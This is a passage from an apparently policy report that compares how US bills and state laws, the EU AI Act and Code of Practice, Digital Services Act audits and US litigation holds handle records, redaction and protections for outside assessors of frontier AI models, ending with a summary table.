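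The under secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The records should make rescoring possible, but the bill doesn't mention keeping the tested checkpoint, so a rerun might still be impossible.

If the under secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the redacted text. This review resembles the arbitration described earlier, except that the verifier can't start it. The bill doesn't explicitly order a developer to restore the text after losing the review, but improper redaction could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

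The bill would give verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost billions of dollars because of a verifier's carelessness could recover nothing from the verifier. Without some protection, small non-profits might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But under the bill, the main penalty for negligence would be losing a licence.

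Employees would get less protection under the FRONTIER Act than under an earlier draft. The draft, released in June, prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no such section in the FRONTIER Act. The summary also describes a ban on state rules about transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk, aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. State whistleblower protections might survive, because retaliation isn't one of the subjects listed. But they partly protect people who report violations of the state laws that the bill would displace.

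### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act relies more on a regulator's power to demand evidence. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk that could affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

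These powers have applied since August 2026. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives an expert working for the Commission much more leverage than an assessor who depends on the developer's invitation.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Authorities may request only evidence that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. An authority that deletes evidence too early could lose material it needs to defend a decision in court, so it should treat a possible appeal as part of that purpose.

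The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories must normally use independent external evaluators as well as their own. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

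To qualify under the Code, evaluators need relevant expertise and suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. In return, signatories promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. Illinois's law, by contrast, protects only the developer's secrets.

Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their models for monitoring after release. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. A signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators a clearer right to publish than any of the US laws gives an assessor.

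For their most capable models, signatories keep detailed descriptions of evaluations and their results for at least ten years after release, but nobody can rescore an evaluation from a description alone. Similarly, the act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep technical documentation for ten years but automatically generated logs for a minimum of only six months.

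The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it could protect an assessor's staff if they reported a developer to the authorities. SB 53 and SB 315 don't protect an assessor's staff in this situation.

### What audits under the Digital Services Act have shown

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors can enter premises, see relevant data and question staff, and the company may not hamper or unduly influence them. An auditor can't serve the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

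The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information, details that would weaken its security, and anything that could undermine public security or harm users. But it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, with reasons for each removal. This is stricter than Illinois's rule, because a regulator with both versions can detect an unjustified redaction without asking for the removed text.

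The first reports, on services including Facebook, TikTok and X, came out in late November 2024. Many services received a negative overall opinion, which a service gets if it fails a single audited duty. The overall opinion therefore doesn't distinguish a missing form from a dangerous failure, and the conclusions on individual duties are far more informative.

The audits also showed how hard it is to test a vague requirement. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but the law doesn't define what meets that standard. Auditors often relied on criteria that the platform had specified. A judgement that a company met its own criteria is much weaker than it looks. Illinois's audits will have the same weakness, because auditors will measure each developer against a framework that the developer wrote.

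Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which was cautious but left gaps in the areas of most public concern. The platforms completed their first risk assessments around August 2023, but the public did not see them until about 15 months later. With a similar delay, a developer might replace an AI model before the public could read about its risks.

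The second round of reports followed in late 2025. Annual reports let readers see whether a company fixed a problem from the previous report, provided the auditor uses similar criteria both times.

### Litigation holds

In the United States, a party that reasonably expects litigation must preserve relevant evidence, even if no one has filed a case yet and its usual schedule calls for deletion. For example, a developer whose model has just attacked another company should probably preserve the transcripts at once. The party's lawyers issue a litigation hold, which is an instruction to stop deleting certain material, including anything that software would otherwise erase automatically.

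Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act on the loss of electronic evidence if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to make up for that harm. It can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it, rather than that the party was careless. This is a stricter test than Brundage and colleagues propose for adverse inferences by assessors, who cannot question a company's staff under oath about why a file disappeared.

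An assessor that isn't a party to a lawsuit usually has no general duty to preserve evidence until it receives a subpoena. But a developer that is a party must preserve material under its control, which can include the assessor's files if the contract lets the developer demand them. If the assessor destroys those files under an ordinary data destruction clause, the developer could breach its duty to preserve evidence, unless the contract suspends deletion during disputes.

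A confidentiality agreement doesn't usually excuse an assessor from complying with a subpoena, so the assessor can't promise a developer that nobody will ever read the assessor's working papers. The assessor can ask the judge for a protective order, which might let only the parties' lawyers and experts see any trade secrets in them.

### The ChatGPT log order

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. This litigation hold affected the private conversations of millions of people. OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their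 chats.

The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business users of OpenAI's API. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI stored the logs separately and said only a small legal and security team could access them.

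Both sides had a good argument. The logs were the most direct evidence of what ChatGPT had produced, and nobody could recreate them after deletion. But almost all of them were irrelevant, and many contained medical, legal or family details that users believed they had deleted. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to erasure, with an exception for data needed for legal claims. Another exception covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify on its own.

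The general duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Preserving only a random sample of deleted chats from the beginning would have protected far more people's privacy, though it might have missed rare examples of copying.

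The episode shows that a court order can override a promise to delete data. If an assessor had tested a model through an ordinary API account in summer 2025, OpenAI would have had to store the replies, including any test questions repeated in them, well past the usual 30 days. A zero data retention agreement would have avoided this, but the assessor would then have held the only copy of the transcripts. The agreement should also require the developer to tell the assessor promptly if a court order affects the assessor's data.

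### The regimes compared

| Regime | Records and retention | Who can see unredacted material | Protection for assessors and staff | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Redacted text: 5 years | No routine outside access | Some safety staff; not assessors | No audit; no duty to keep transcripts |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Redacted text: 5 years | No routine outside access | General state law only | No audit; no whistleblower section |
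| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer keeps audit report: deployment plus 5 years | Auditor, under the developer's security rules | Fee can't depend on result; some safety staff | Developer can restrict notes; officials get redacted report |
| California, AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | Auditor keeps reports and support: 10 years | Depends on the audit | Independence rules | No duty to be audited |
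| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed verifiers | Developer and verifier keep reports and support: 5 years | Verifier; federal officials on request | Broad immunity for verifiers | Not law; no whistleblower section |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Descriptions of evaluations: 10 years | Commission and its experts, on request | Non-retaliation promise; whistleblower directive | Code is voluntary; transcripts not clearly covered |
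| EU Digital Services Act | Documents supporting risk assessments: 3 years | Auditor, Commission and national regulator | Ban on undue influence | Vague duties; slow publication |
| US litigation hold | Relevant evidence: until the dispute ends | Parties and court, often under a protective order | Protective orders for secrets | Starts only when someone expects a lawsuit; can override users' deletions |
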